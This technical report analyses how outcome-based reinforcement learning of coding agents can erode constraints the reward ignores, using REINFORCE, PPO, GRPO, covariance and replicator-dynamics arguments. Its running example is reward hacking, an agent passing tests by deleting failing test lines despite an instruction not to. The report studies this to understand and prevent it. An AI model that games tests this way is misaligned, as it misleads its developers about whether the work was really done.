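# How constraints the reward ignores survive or erode during outcome-based reinforcement learning

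## What the reward sees and how a policy-gradient update works

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to train coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands in a software project. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, adds the instruction "do not edit the tests", and sets the reward to 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail. The agent can earn the 1 by fixing the bug or by deleting the failing line from the test file, because the scoring program only checks whether the tests pass.

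The instruction in this example is an unrewarded constraint, meaning a requirement that the model has been given or habitually meets, but that the reward does not measure. The constraint may be unwritten. For example, a model may have learned in earlier training to leave unrelated files alone, and a reward for passing tests does not measure that either. Over hundreds or thousands of updates, the compliance rate, which is the probability that an attempt respects the constraint, may stay the same, fall or even rise. Working out which will happen requires knowing what the reward measures and how the algorithm uses it.

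### Four kinds of rollout

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result passes a check, and checks vary in how much they cover. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models on a single competition problem whose answer is 117. In one condition, a response earned 1 if its final answer matched and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess received the same reward as a derivation. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used a far stricter check. Their model writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software verifies every step, so a proof with a wrong step fails, but a needlessly long one can still pass.

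Developers can also include a requirement in the reward. When Clay and colleagues rewarded a model for producing a certain film quotation anywhere in its response, they added a length penalty to keep it from earning the reward by rambling. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training recipe for science and mathematics questions, multiplies an accuracy score by a format score, so a correct answer in the wrong format earns less. The rewards in these two cases account for length and format, whereas the reward in the example above does not account for the ban on editing tests.

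Some vocabulary makes the example easier to calculate with. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response, or one complete sequence of actions, that the training algorithm samples from the policy. Every rollout either respects the constraint or breaks it, and either earns the reward or misses it, which gives four cells:

- A compliant success leaves the tests alone and fixes the bug.
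- A compliant failure leaves the tests alone, and the bug is still there at the end.
- A violating success edits the tests, and they pass.
- A violating failure edits the tests and they fail anyway, perhaps because the agent deleted the wrong line.

For example, one prompt might have an easy bug and another a hard one. On both, 1% of rollouts edit the tests, and 90% of those edits succeed, since deleting a failing line takes about the same effort however hard the bug is to fix. Compliant rollouts succeed 20% of the time on the easy prompt but only 0.1% of the time on the hard one. Multiplying each behavior's frequency by its success or failure rate gives the probability of each cell.

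| Cell | Reward | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant success | 1 | 0.198 | 0.00099 |
| Compliant failure | 0 | 0.792 | 0.98901 |
| Violating success | 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Violating failure | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

These round numbers are illustrative, not measured. The compliance rate is 99% on both prompts, so someone who looked only at how often the agent edits tests could not tell the prompts apart. On the easy prompt, 20.7% of rollouts earn a reward of 1, and about one in 23 of those broke the instruction. On the hard prompt, just under 1% earn it, and about nine in ten of those broke the instruction. The only information the training algorithm receives about a rollout's cell is the reward, which is 1 for both compliant and violating successes.

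### From a score to a change in the weights

Policy-gradient methods use such scores to change the model. They use the model's own rollouts to estimate which small change to its weights would raise the average reward, then take a step in that direction. A single update works as follows.

1. The algorithm gives the policy a prompt x (here the bug report together with the ban on editing tests) and samples a response y. The policy assigns this response a probability π_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the model's weights.
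2. The scoring program returns the reward r.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b, an estimate of what a rollout for this prompt usually earns. The difference r − b is the advantage: how much better or worse this rollout did than expected.
4. The algorithm changes the weights so as to raise the log-probability of the rollout if the advantage is positive and lower it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

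As a formula:

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, α is the learning rate (a small positive number that sets the step size), and ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The rule comes from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which calls it REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The three factors in that name correspond, in order, to the three on the right-hand side of the rule.

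Williams also proved that if α is a constant and the baseline does not depend on the response being evaluated, the average of Δθ over many samples equals α times the gradient of the expected reward. This holds only for the average, so any single rollout can move the weights in a direction that lowers the expected reward.

The baseline b does not change that average. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over the policy's own responses is the gradient of the constant 1, which is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero. A good baseline reduces the noise in the updates. On the easy prompt, the natural choice is the success rate, 0.207, which gives every success an advantage of 1 − 0.207 = +0.793 and every failure an advantage of −0.207. With b = 0, successes would get +1 and failures 0, and the average update would be the same, but individual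 updates would be noisier.

The rollout that fixed the bug and the rollout that deleted the failing line both get +0.793. Failed rollouts get −0.207 whether or not they violated the constraint.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout also gets the same advantage. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Williams covered this case with an "episodic" version of the rule, in which a single reward arrives after a series of steps and multiplies the sum of their gradients. If a successful rollout that violates the constraint consists of forty commands, the one that deletes the failing line gets an advantage of +0.793, and so do the other thirty-nine, whether or not they were useful.

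The loss should leave out the prompt's tokens. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course on post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text), lists including them among the silent bugs that developers should look for. In a correct implementation, a prompt instruction such as "do not edit the tests" affects which responses are probable, but the update never raises or lowers the probability of the instruction's own words.

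### Reusing rollouts: the clipped ratio

REINFORCE makes one update per sample, which is wasteful when each sample is a long session of an agent at work. The obvious remedy is to take several gradient steps on the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that this often leads to destructively large changes in the policy, and they introduced PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) to prevent that. For each token, PPO tracks the ratio

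ρ = π_θ(token | context) / π_old(token | context)

where π_old is the policy that produced the rollout and π_θ is the policy as it now stands, some gradient steps later. The algorithm then maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The authors suggest ε = 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 at the time of sampling. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.12; if negative, it stops rewarding further decreases at 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when the token has drifted in the wrong direction, because the unclipped term then applies and the correction goes through in full.

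*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a way of approximating a trust region, which limits how far one update can move the policy, without the computational overhead of stricter methods. In the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or penalty. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

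Lambert points out that the clip has no effect if the algorithm takes a single step on the whole batch and then samples a new one. In that case π_θ and π_old are the same policy, so every ratio is 1 and PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient.

### Groups as baselines

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, did away with the critic. Its algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

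A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token of the rollout gets this A_i, and the rest is PPO's clipped objective.

Suppose the algorithm samples eight rollouts on the easy prompt and two of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If one of the two successes passed by editing the tests, it still gets +1.73. The fewer successes a mixed group has, the larger the advantage of each. If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) states that the model learns nothing from such a group. In their training,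 He and colleagues skip these groups and update only after collecting a full batch of rollouts with nonzero advantages.

The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so the baseline depends on the response being evaluated, contrary to Williams's condition. RLOO, a related method that Lambert describes, avoids this by comparing each rollout's reward with the average of the others. Subtracting the full group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the RLOO value, or seven eighths of it in a group of eight, which only shortens the step. Dividing by the standard deviation does more, because it rescales each group's update by an amount that depends on the rewards in that group. Without the division, the eight rollouts above would each have an advantage of +0.75 or −0.25.

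### The KL penalty

GRPO as first published has one more part. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before the reinforcement learning, and the objective charges the trained policy for moving away from it. In the whole-response notation of He and colleagues, which is simpler than the original token-by-token form, GRPO maximises

(1/G) × the sum over the group of min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

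where ρ_i is now the probability ratio for the whole of rollout i. The last term is the KL penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses that the trained policy produces. A response that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference policy contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to that average. A response that has become half as likely contributes −0.69, but the trained policy produces such responses less often, and the full average is never negative. The coefficient β sets the price. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question; He and colleagues began with 0.02 and 32. The penalty applies to any departure from what the reference policy does, including a change in how often it complies with an instruction.

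The clipped ratio compares the policy with π_old, the version that sampled the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference policy, π_ref. π_old is updated with every batch, but π_ref usually stays fixed, so the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved since training began. The original PPO paper also tested a KL penalty, but that one measured distance from π_old and did worse than clipping. Some versions update π_ref too. For example, an iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* replaces it with the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty no longer counts earlier drift.

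Implementations also differ in where they put the penalty. Earlier PPO implementations typically subtracted it from the reward at each token, so it became part of the advantages. GRPO keeps it as a separate term and computes advantages from rewards alone.

### What current recipes keep

Developers of agents have been dropping one of these parts, the KL penalty to a reference policy. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the same course that it is disappearing from the 2026 recipes for models that use tools. The team behind GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, without a KL penalty or a reference policy. Lambert and his co-authors tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

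The ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy has become more important over the same period, because long sessions with many turns make the two policies drift apart. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi discard a token's gradient when its ratio is too far from 1, whereas PPO clips the ratio. Lambert also describes GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole response, and CISPO, which uses the clipped ratio as a fixed weight on the ordinary policy gradient.

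Other recipes from 2026 combine these parts differently. *Agents-K1*, which trains a model to extract entities and relations from text, uses all four: the group mean, division by the standard deviation, clipping, and a KL penalty to the frozen starting model. *Aryabhata 2* keeps the group mean and a clip with a separate upper limit, but drops the division and the penalty. It has no reference policy because a second copy of the model did not fit in memory on the two GPUs available. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, who train small models on text puzzles, also subtract the group mean and omit the division and the penalty.

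## Theory of the exact update: compliance moves only with its correlation to reward

Under two assumptions, a few lines of algebra give the effect of training on the compliance rate. The first is that every possible response has its own adjustable probability, so raising one lowers the others only because probabilities must sum to 1. The second is that the algorithm computes its update from all possible responses, weighted by probability, instead of from a few samples. Neither assumption holds for a real language model, and later sections drop them one at a time.

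### The covariance rule

The simplest update of this kind multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor that depends on its advantage:

π_new(y) = π(y) × [1 + α(r(y) − R)]

Here α again sets the step size, and the baseline R is the average reward under the current policy. The new probabilities still sum to 1 because the advantages average to zero.

Let s(y) be 1 if the response respects the constraint and 0 if it breaks it, so that the compliance rate c is the average of s(y). Multiplying the update by s(y) and summing over all responses gives

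Δc = α × (average of s·r − c × R) = α × Cov(s, r)

The covariance Cov(s, r) is positive if compliance and reward tend to occur together and negative if reward tends to come with violations. To express it in success rates, let p_c be the success rate of compliant rollouts and p_v that of violating ones. Only compliant successes contribute to the average of s·r, which is therefore c × p_c. The average reward R is c × p_c + (1 − c) × p_v. Substituting both gives

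Δc = α × c(1 − c) × (p_c − p_v)

On the easy prompt from the previous section, the compliance rate changes by 0.99 × 0.01 × (0.2 − 0.9), or about −0.0069, per unit of step size. With α = 0.1, one step lowers it from 99% to 98.93%.

The change is zero in two situations. The first is when all rollouts comply or none do, because c(1 − c) is then zero. A violation with zero probability stays at zero under the update, even if it would always earn the reward. The second is when complying and violating rollouts succeed equally often. For example, an instruction to write code comments in British spelling has no effect on whether the tests pass, so the exact update does not change compliance with it, even if the model follows it only half the time. The change can also be positive. An agent that obeys an instruction to run the tests before finishing will probably fix more bugs, and outcome-based training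 then raises compliance even though the reward never measures it.

The rule applies to each prompt separately. If a model complies more on easy prompts than on hard ones, compliance and success will correlate across the whole training set, but that correlation does not change the compliance rate on any single prompt. To find the direction of the drift, a developer has to compare the rewards of complying and violating rollouts for the same prompt.

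On the hard prompt, where compliant rollouts succeed only 0.1% of the time, the rule gives a rate of −0.0089. Compliance falls only slightly faster than on the easy prompt because violating rollouts succeed 90% of the time on both, which accounts for most of the gap in success rates between violating and compliant rollouts. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the reward, as GRPO does, makes the difference between the prompts larger. The standard deviation is about 0.41 on the easy prompt and 0.10 on the hard one, so the rates become −0.017 and −0.089.

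### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have a more general version of this rule. In 1970 George Price showed that the change in a population's average trait under natural selection depends on the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for a model in training. The population consists of prompt–response pairs, a trait is any property that one can score on such a pair, and T is the trait's average score. They define ω as the new probability of a pair divided by the old one. Then

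ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

The first part, the selection term, accounts for probability moving between responses with more of the trait and responses with less. The second, the transmission term, accounts for changes in a response's own score. Whether a rollout edited the tests depends only on the rollout, so its score never changes and the transmission term is zero. If ω is the factor 1 + α(r − R) from the update above, the selection term is exactly the covariance rule.

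Transmission can matter for traits measured inside the network. Suppose a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) seems to track an intention to obey. Training may change how the network represents that intention, and the same response would then get a different score along that direction.

Soubki and colleagues call it "trait hitchhiking" when selection changes a trait that the reward does not target. They first demonstrate it with a simulated policy small enough to measure exactly. The policy chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and all 16 are equally likely at the start. Each action has a hidden quality drawn from a normal distribution, and higher quality makes a reward of 1 more likely. Some actions also have a trait. The reward ignores the trait, but the experimenters control how common it is and how strongly it correlates with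 quality. They train the policy with 2,000 GRPO updates, each on 64 prompts with eight sampled actions per prompt, without clipping or a KL penalty.

With the same reward function in every condition, the trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. A trait that no action had could not change in frequency, which corresponds to the zero at full compliance.

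In the same simulation, the changes computed from the Price equation matched the measured ones. This match was guaranteed, because ω is defined from the probabilities after the update, so the equation holds for any update. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) likewise describes the equation as a notation for dividing up a change, with no assumptions about the cause. The substantive result is that the sign of the trait's correlation with quality predicted whether the trait increased or decreased. The simulation also started from a policy with no existing tendencies, so it is weak evidence about a model that already complies 99% of the time.

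For language models nobody can sum over all responses, so the covariance has to come from samples. In one test, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics problems and tracked 15 internal features. They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the later layers, which kept the transmission term at zero. Over 20 updates, features that initially went with correct answers generally became more active, and features that went with wrong answers became less active. The estimated changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.98. Most of the movement stopped after three to five updates, although accuracy on the training problems kept improving. (A second test, with hints of varying reliability, belongs with the training experiments in a later section.)

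A correlation at the start of training therefore may not last. The paper describes its equation as a method of accounting that cannot forecast a whole run. A forecast requires an assumption about how each update changes the success rates that determine the next update.

### Following the update to its end

That forecast is easy for the multiplicative update, which corresponds to a method called the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient method measures the length of a step in logits, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. The natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities themselves change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that, for a softmax over a finite set of options, the natural gradient adds each option's reward to its logit, in proportion to the step size. The probabilities then follow the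 replicator equation from biology, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average fitness.

At each discrete step, the algorithm multiplies each probability by e^(αr) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this standard form of the replicator dynamics produces the same sequence of policies as the natural-gradient update when every action has its own logit. For small α, this update is the same as the one in the covariance rule.

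With a reward of 0 or 1, each step multiplies the probability of every successful response by the same factor, so the ratio of violating to compliant successes never changes. This ratio is 0.009 to 0.198, or 1 to 22, on the easy prompt and 0.009 to 0.00099, or about 9 to 1, on the hard prompt. The probability of failure shrinks toward zero, eventually leaving only successes in these proportions. The table shows the violation rate during training, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

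| Training time | Violations, easy prompt | Violations, hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 54% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 90% |

The erosion stops on the easy prompt because compliant rollouts improve too. By time 5, they succeed 97% of the time, so violating the constraint has almost no advantage left. On the hard prompt, compliant rollouts also improve, but they start from a success rate of 0.1%, and most rollouts violate the constraint before the compliant ones catch up.

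Under these assumptions, a developer could predict the final violation rate before training. It equals the fraction of the untrained model's successful rollouts that violate the constraint, (1 − c)p_v / (c × p_c + (1 − c)p_v).

The ratio of violating to compliant successes stays fixed only if both earn exactly the same reward. Suppose the developer adds a small length penalty, and a proper bug fix earns 0.95 instead of 1 because it is longer than a deleted line. The ratio then grows by a factor of e^0.05 per unit of training time. On the easy prompt, where the ratio starts at 1 to 22, violations would make up half of all successes at about time 62, and their share would keep rising. By then nearly every rollout would have been passing the tests for a long time, and the average reward curve would look flat.

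### Ordinary gradient steps do not keep the ratio

Policy-gradient training of language models normally uses ordinary gradients, which behave differently even in this idealised setting. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), which uses the replicator equation to analyse training, calls it an idealised simplification that the authors chose because it is easy to solve. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive the ordinary version for a policy trained on a single prompt with exact gradients. If every response has its own logit, that logit changes at the rate

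probability of the response × its advantage

This update depends on each response's probability, unlike the natural-gradient update, so of two responses with the same reward, the logit of the more probable one grows faster. If each cell of the easy prompt were a single response, the logit of the compliant success would grow 22 times as fast as that of the violating success. This usually favours an existing habit of compliance, provided that the compliant responses also succeed.

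*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that ordinary gradient training concentrates probability on the top-scoring options, but not how the probability divides among them. For rewards of 0 and 1, a short calculation determines the division. Each response has a weight u, equal to e raised to its logit, and its probability is u divided by the sum of all weights. The growth rule then implies that, for any two successful responses, 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ stays constant during training.

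On the easy prompt, with starting weights equal to the starting probabilities, that constant is 1/0.009 − 1/0.198, or about 106. The weight of the compliant success grows without limit, but the weight of the violating success starts at 0.009 and can never exceed 1/106, or about 0.0094. The violation rate first rises to about 1.3%, because the compliant failures lose probability and every other cell gains some of it. It falls to 0.5% by the time 96% of rollouts succeed, and then tends to zero.

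On the hard prompt, the violating success is the more probable one, so the same calculation has it taking over completely.

The result also depends on how probability is spread within a cell. There may be a thousand slightly different ways to write a correct patch, but only one obvious way to delete a failing line. If the easy prompt's 0.198 probability of compliant success is split evenly among a thousand patches, each has a probability of 0.000198, and the single deletion, at 0.009, is about 45 times as likely as any of them. The deletion's probability then grows fastest and converges to 1.

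| Starting point | Final violations, natural gradient | Final violations, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, one response per cell | 4.3% | 0% |
| Hard prompt, one response per cell | 90% | 100% |
| Easy prompt, compliant successes spread over 1,000 patches | 4.3% | 100% |

In a real model, the thousand patches would share most of their tokens and would probably rise together, so the last row is an extreme case. Even so, ordinary gradients do not always protect the behaviour that is more common overall.

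The two kinds of update also differ in how quickly very rare violations become common. Suppose a task cannot be solved without breaking the constraint, and there is a single violating response, which always succeeds. Under the natural gradient, a violation that starts at 1% reaches 50% at time 4.6, and one that starts at one in a billion reaches 50% at time 20.7. Under the ordinary gradient, the corresponding times are about 54 and 500 million. Times can be compared only within each method, because the two use different units. Starting at one in a billion instead of 1% multiplies the time to reach 50% by about 4.5 under the natural gradient and by about 9 million under the ordinary gradient.

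Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this protection. Suppose a flawed reward differs from the correct one only on responses that the initial policy rarely produces. If those responses are rare enough, the policies trained on the two rewards stay close for a limited training time. A violating success fits this description because it gets a reward of 1 and should get 0. The guarantee is weak because the permitted probability of such responses shrinks exponentially with training time. For one unit of time, a tolerance of 5% and the simplest version of their setup, the initial probability of violations must be below about five in a million, far less than the 1% in the example.

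Shang and colleagues' main theorem concerns rewards with partial credit. It shows that a fairly probable response with a mediocre reward can attract probability and stall training near it for an arbitrarily long time, even if a better but less probable response exists. Suppose the reward were the fraction of tests passed, and honest attempts usually passed 60% of them. Deleting the failing tests would score 100%, but an ordinary gradient could keep the policy near the honest attempts for a long time. The natural gradient would give the deletion a steady advantage from the start. Shang and colleagues regard such stalling as a defect because it also delays good solutions.

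### Does training search for the highest-scoring policy?

These calculations bear on an older dispute about what reward does to a model. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and need not become something the trained agent wants. In his example, an agent gets a reward when it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever the agent was doing at the time, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The agent could also get the reward by seizing the button that delivers it, but training has not strengthened that behaviour if the agent has never done it.

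He anticipates the objection that training selects for agents that score highly, and answers that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a training environment is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. He adds that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that care about fitness as such. He also rejects arguments based on theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy, because these theorems require the agent to try every action, and real agents do not. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

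Turner's argument is about what agents come to value, but it also applies to constraints. If every successful rollout in training left the tests unmodified, then training selected equally for passing the tests and for leaving them unmodified. In this case, c(1 − c) is zero.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that gradient descent does select for high-reward policies. A sophisticated model that picks the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, so he expects training to favor the reward-seeking model over time. Limited exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by reasoning about what the raters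 will like. Steven Byrnes thought that if reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent may come to want either one or both, and that it is hard to predict which. He would have weakened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily".

For an unrewarded constraint, the arithmetic narrows the disagreement to whether the model ever produces violations that succeed, and whether and for how long violating rollouts score better than compliant ones. Both can be measured. In the running example, 0.9% of rollouts are successful violations, so Turner's argument from missing exploration does not apply to either prompt. Christiano's argument implies pressure toward violations only while they score better. A policy that fixes every bug without touching the tests already has the maximum score, so an exact search for the highest score gains nothing by changing it. The length penalty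 in the earlier example removes that protection, and Christiano and Finnveden expect small imperfections of this kind in practice.

### Selection in a sandbox

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) defends a strong version of the selection argument with a model from evolutionary economics. In the model, a lineage is a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy takes either a task action, which completes the task, or a conduct action, which observes a rule. Each copy that takes the action the environment rewards produces m copies, and the others produce none. In a sandbox, where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, the environment always rewards the task action.

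A lineage that sends a share f of its copies to the task action then grows by a factor of m × f per generation. A lineage with f = 2% grows twice as fast as one with f = 1%, and growth is fastest at f = 100%. Brennan and colleagues conclude that a sandbox favours a policy that always does the task, whatever objectives the designers gave the agent, because selection acts only on behaviour.

The proof is correct, but it covers only situations where an agent cannot both complete the task and follow the rule. In this report's terms, compliant rollouts in the model never succeed and violating ones always do, so the covariance rule becomes Δc = −α × c(1 − c), the fastest erosion possible at a given compliance rate. The hard prompt comes close to this, with a compliant success rate of 0.1%, but on the easy prompt an agent can fix the bug and leave the tests alone.

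Brennan and colleagues also ask how long good conduct lasts once an agent enters a sandbox. They start with a learner that counts how often the environment has rewarded each action in a given situation, and takes each action in proportion to its count. Suppose people have rewarded the conduct action n_H times in a situation and never the task action. After n exposures to the same situation in the sandbox, the learner takes the task action with probability

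(1 + n) / (2 + n_H + n)

if it began with one imaginary observation of each kind. It takes n_H sandbox exposures to bring this to one half, so a habit formed over 1,000 exposures takes 1,000 to reverse. The first violation comes much sooner. If an evaluator checks one decision per exposure, a violation becomes more likely than not after 37 exposures for a habit of depth 1,000, and after 12 for a habit of depth 100. The waiting time grows only with the square root of the depth.

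How quickly a habit reverses depends heavily on the learner's memory. If the learner instead moves its probability a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome each time, the habit in the sandbox reverses within seven exposures, however long it took to form.

Unlike a policy gradient, both learners register which action the environment would have rewarded even when they took the other one, so they can learn to violate a constraint without ever having tried it. A closer comparison to a policy gradient is a set of small neural networks that Brennan and colleagues trained with REINFORCE. The networks saw 144 situations, in 60 of which people never rewarded the task action. After 20,000 rounds with human-style rewards, the networks took the conduct action in those 60 situations with near certainty. The experimenters then rewarded only the task action for 3,000 rounds.

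A network that trained only on its newest observation took the task action with probability 1.0 after about ten sandbox exposures per situation, while one that also replayed its entire history kept taking the conduct action. The language-model training described in the previous section discards rollouts after a few updates, so it is more like the network without replay. The exact rule would predict very slow change from a starting point so near full compliance. The network may have changed faster because it used the same weights for all 144 situations, which could have let rewards for the task action in other situations carry over to these 60. Brennan and colleagues caution that the experiments do not establish that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

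## What changes when the update is computed from a few sampled rollouts

For a language model, GRPO can only estimate the exact update from a group of G rollouts per prompt. We assume for now that every response still has its own adjustable probability, so sampling is the only change.

### How often a group contains a violation

If a rollout breaks the constraint with probability v, a group of G rollouts contains at least one violation with probability

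1 − (1 − v)^G

In the running example v is 1%, so a group of 16 contains a violation about 15% of the time. A group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, contains one 47% of the time. If v is 0.1%, a group of 16 contains a violation 1.6% of the time.

In the other 85% of groups of 16, every rollout complies. Some rollouts may pass the tests while others fail, but rule-breaking cannot explain the difference, so these groups provide no direct information about the constraint.

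The violation rate can still move a little, because probabilities must sum to 1. Subtracting the group mean makes the advantages sum to zero, which leaves the logits of all unsampled responses unchanged. Suppose three of 16 compliant rollouts on the easy prompt succeed. Compliant failures hold most of the probability and lose some of it, so rescaling raises the violation rate from 1% to 1.02% at a step size of 0.1. Late in training, when most rollouts succeed, rescaling lowers the violation rate. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes only this second case, in which an unsampled response loses probability as the sampled successes gain it.

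A whole batch of 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each nearly always contains violations, about ten on average. But GRPO compares each violating rollout's reward only with the rewards in its group, which contains the 15 other rollouts for the same prompt.

A group can also change the policy while missing a rare kind of success. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability of this event. Let μ be the probability of any success and τ the probability of the rare kind. The group must contain no success of the rare kind, but at least one other success and at least one failure, which happens with probability

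(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

For violating successes on the easy prompt, τ is 0.009 and μ is 0.207. The formula gives 31% for groups of two, 84% for groups of 16, 56% for groups of 64 and 10% for groups of 256. Very small groups often have uniform rewards and produce no update, while very large groups usually include the rare success, so groups in between are the most likely to produce an update that misses it.

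Plyusov and colleagues checked the consequences in a simulated policy with 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size. At intermediate sizes, though, most correct actions lost probability to a small subset of the correct ones. Plyusov and colleagues caution against treating the exact group sizes as predictions for language models.

### Advantages in a group of 16

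If k of the G rollouts succeed, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Substituting these into GRPO's advantage gives

advantage of a success = +√((G − k)/k)

advantage of a failure = −√(k/(G − k))

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formulas, which Youssef Mroueh had also derived. The advantage depends on nothing about the rollouts except k and G. The table applies the formulas to groups of 16. It also includes the violating rollout's advantage in a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

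| Group of 16 | Violating rollout | Compliant successes | Compliant failures | Violating rollout, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed or all fail, with or without violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One violating success, 15 compliant failures | +3.87 | none | −0.26 | +0.94 |
| One violating success, 7 compliant successes, 8 compliant failures | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.50 |
| One violating success, 14 compliant successes, 1 compliant failure | +0.26 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 |
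| One violating failure, 15 compliant successes | −3.87 | +0.26 | none | −0.94 |

A successful rollout that violates the constraint therefore gets its largest push when honest attempts fail. When it is one of eight successes, it gets the same +1 as the compliant ones, and when every rollout passes, it gets no push. Only the last row strongly discourages a violation, but it requires an edit to fail on a prompt where nearly every honest attempt succeeds. In the running example, only one edit in ten fails.

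Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when a group has only one success. That success gets 3.87 times the advantage of a success in a balanced group, compared with about 1.9 times (0.94 to 0.50) without the division.

### One success changes the other fifteen advantages

In the table's second row, one rollout passes by editing the tests, which also lowers the advantages of the 15 honest failures. Without the edit, all 16 rollouts would have failed and every advantage would have been zero. Instead, each honest attempt gets an advantage of −0.26, including any that came close to a real fix.

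*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this side effect for rewards that a second assessment does not support. If one rollout in a group gets a positive reward of any size and the other n get 0, the rewarded rollout's advantage is √n and each of the others gets −1/√n. In a group of 16, these are +3.87 and −0.26. If a developer later detects that the rewarded rollout was bad and multiplies its advantage by zero, the other fifteen still have advantages of −0.26.

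STAR-GRPO scores each rollout twice and uses the disagreement between the two scores to assign it a reliability between 0 and 1. It applies these reliabilities before computing the group's baseline, so a reward with low reliability barely moves the baseline. If one outlier has reliability ε and the rest of the group is trusted, the outlier's advantage is at most ε in size and each other rollout's is at most ε/n.

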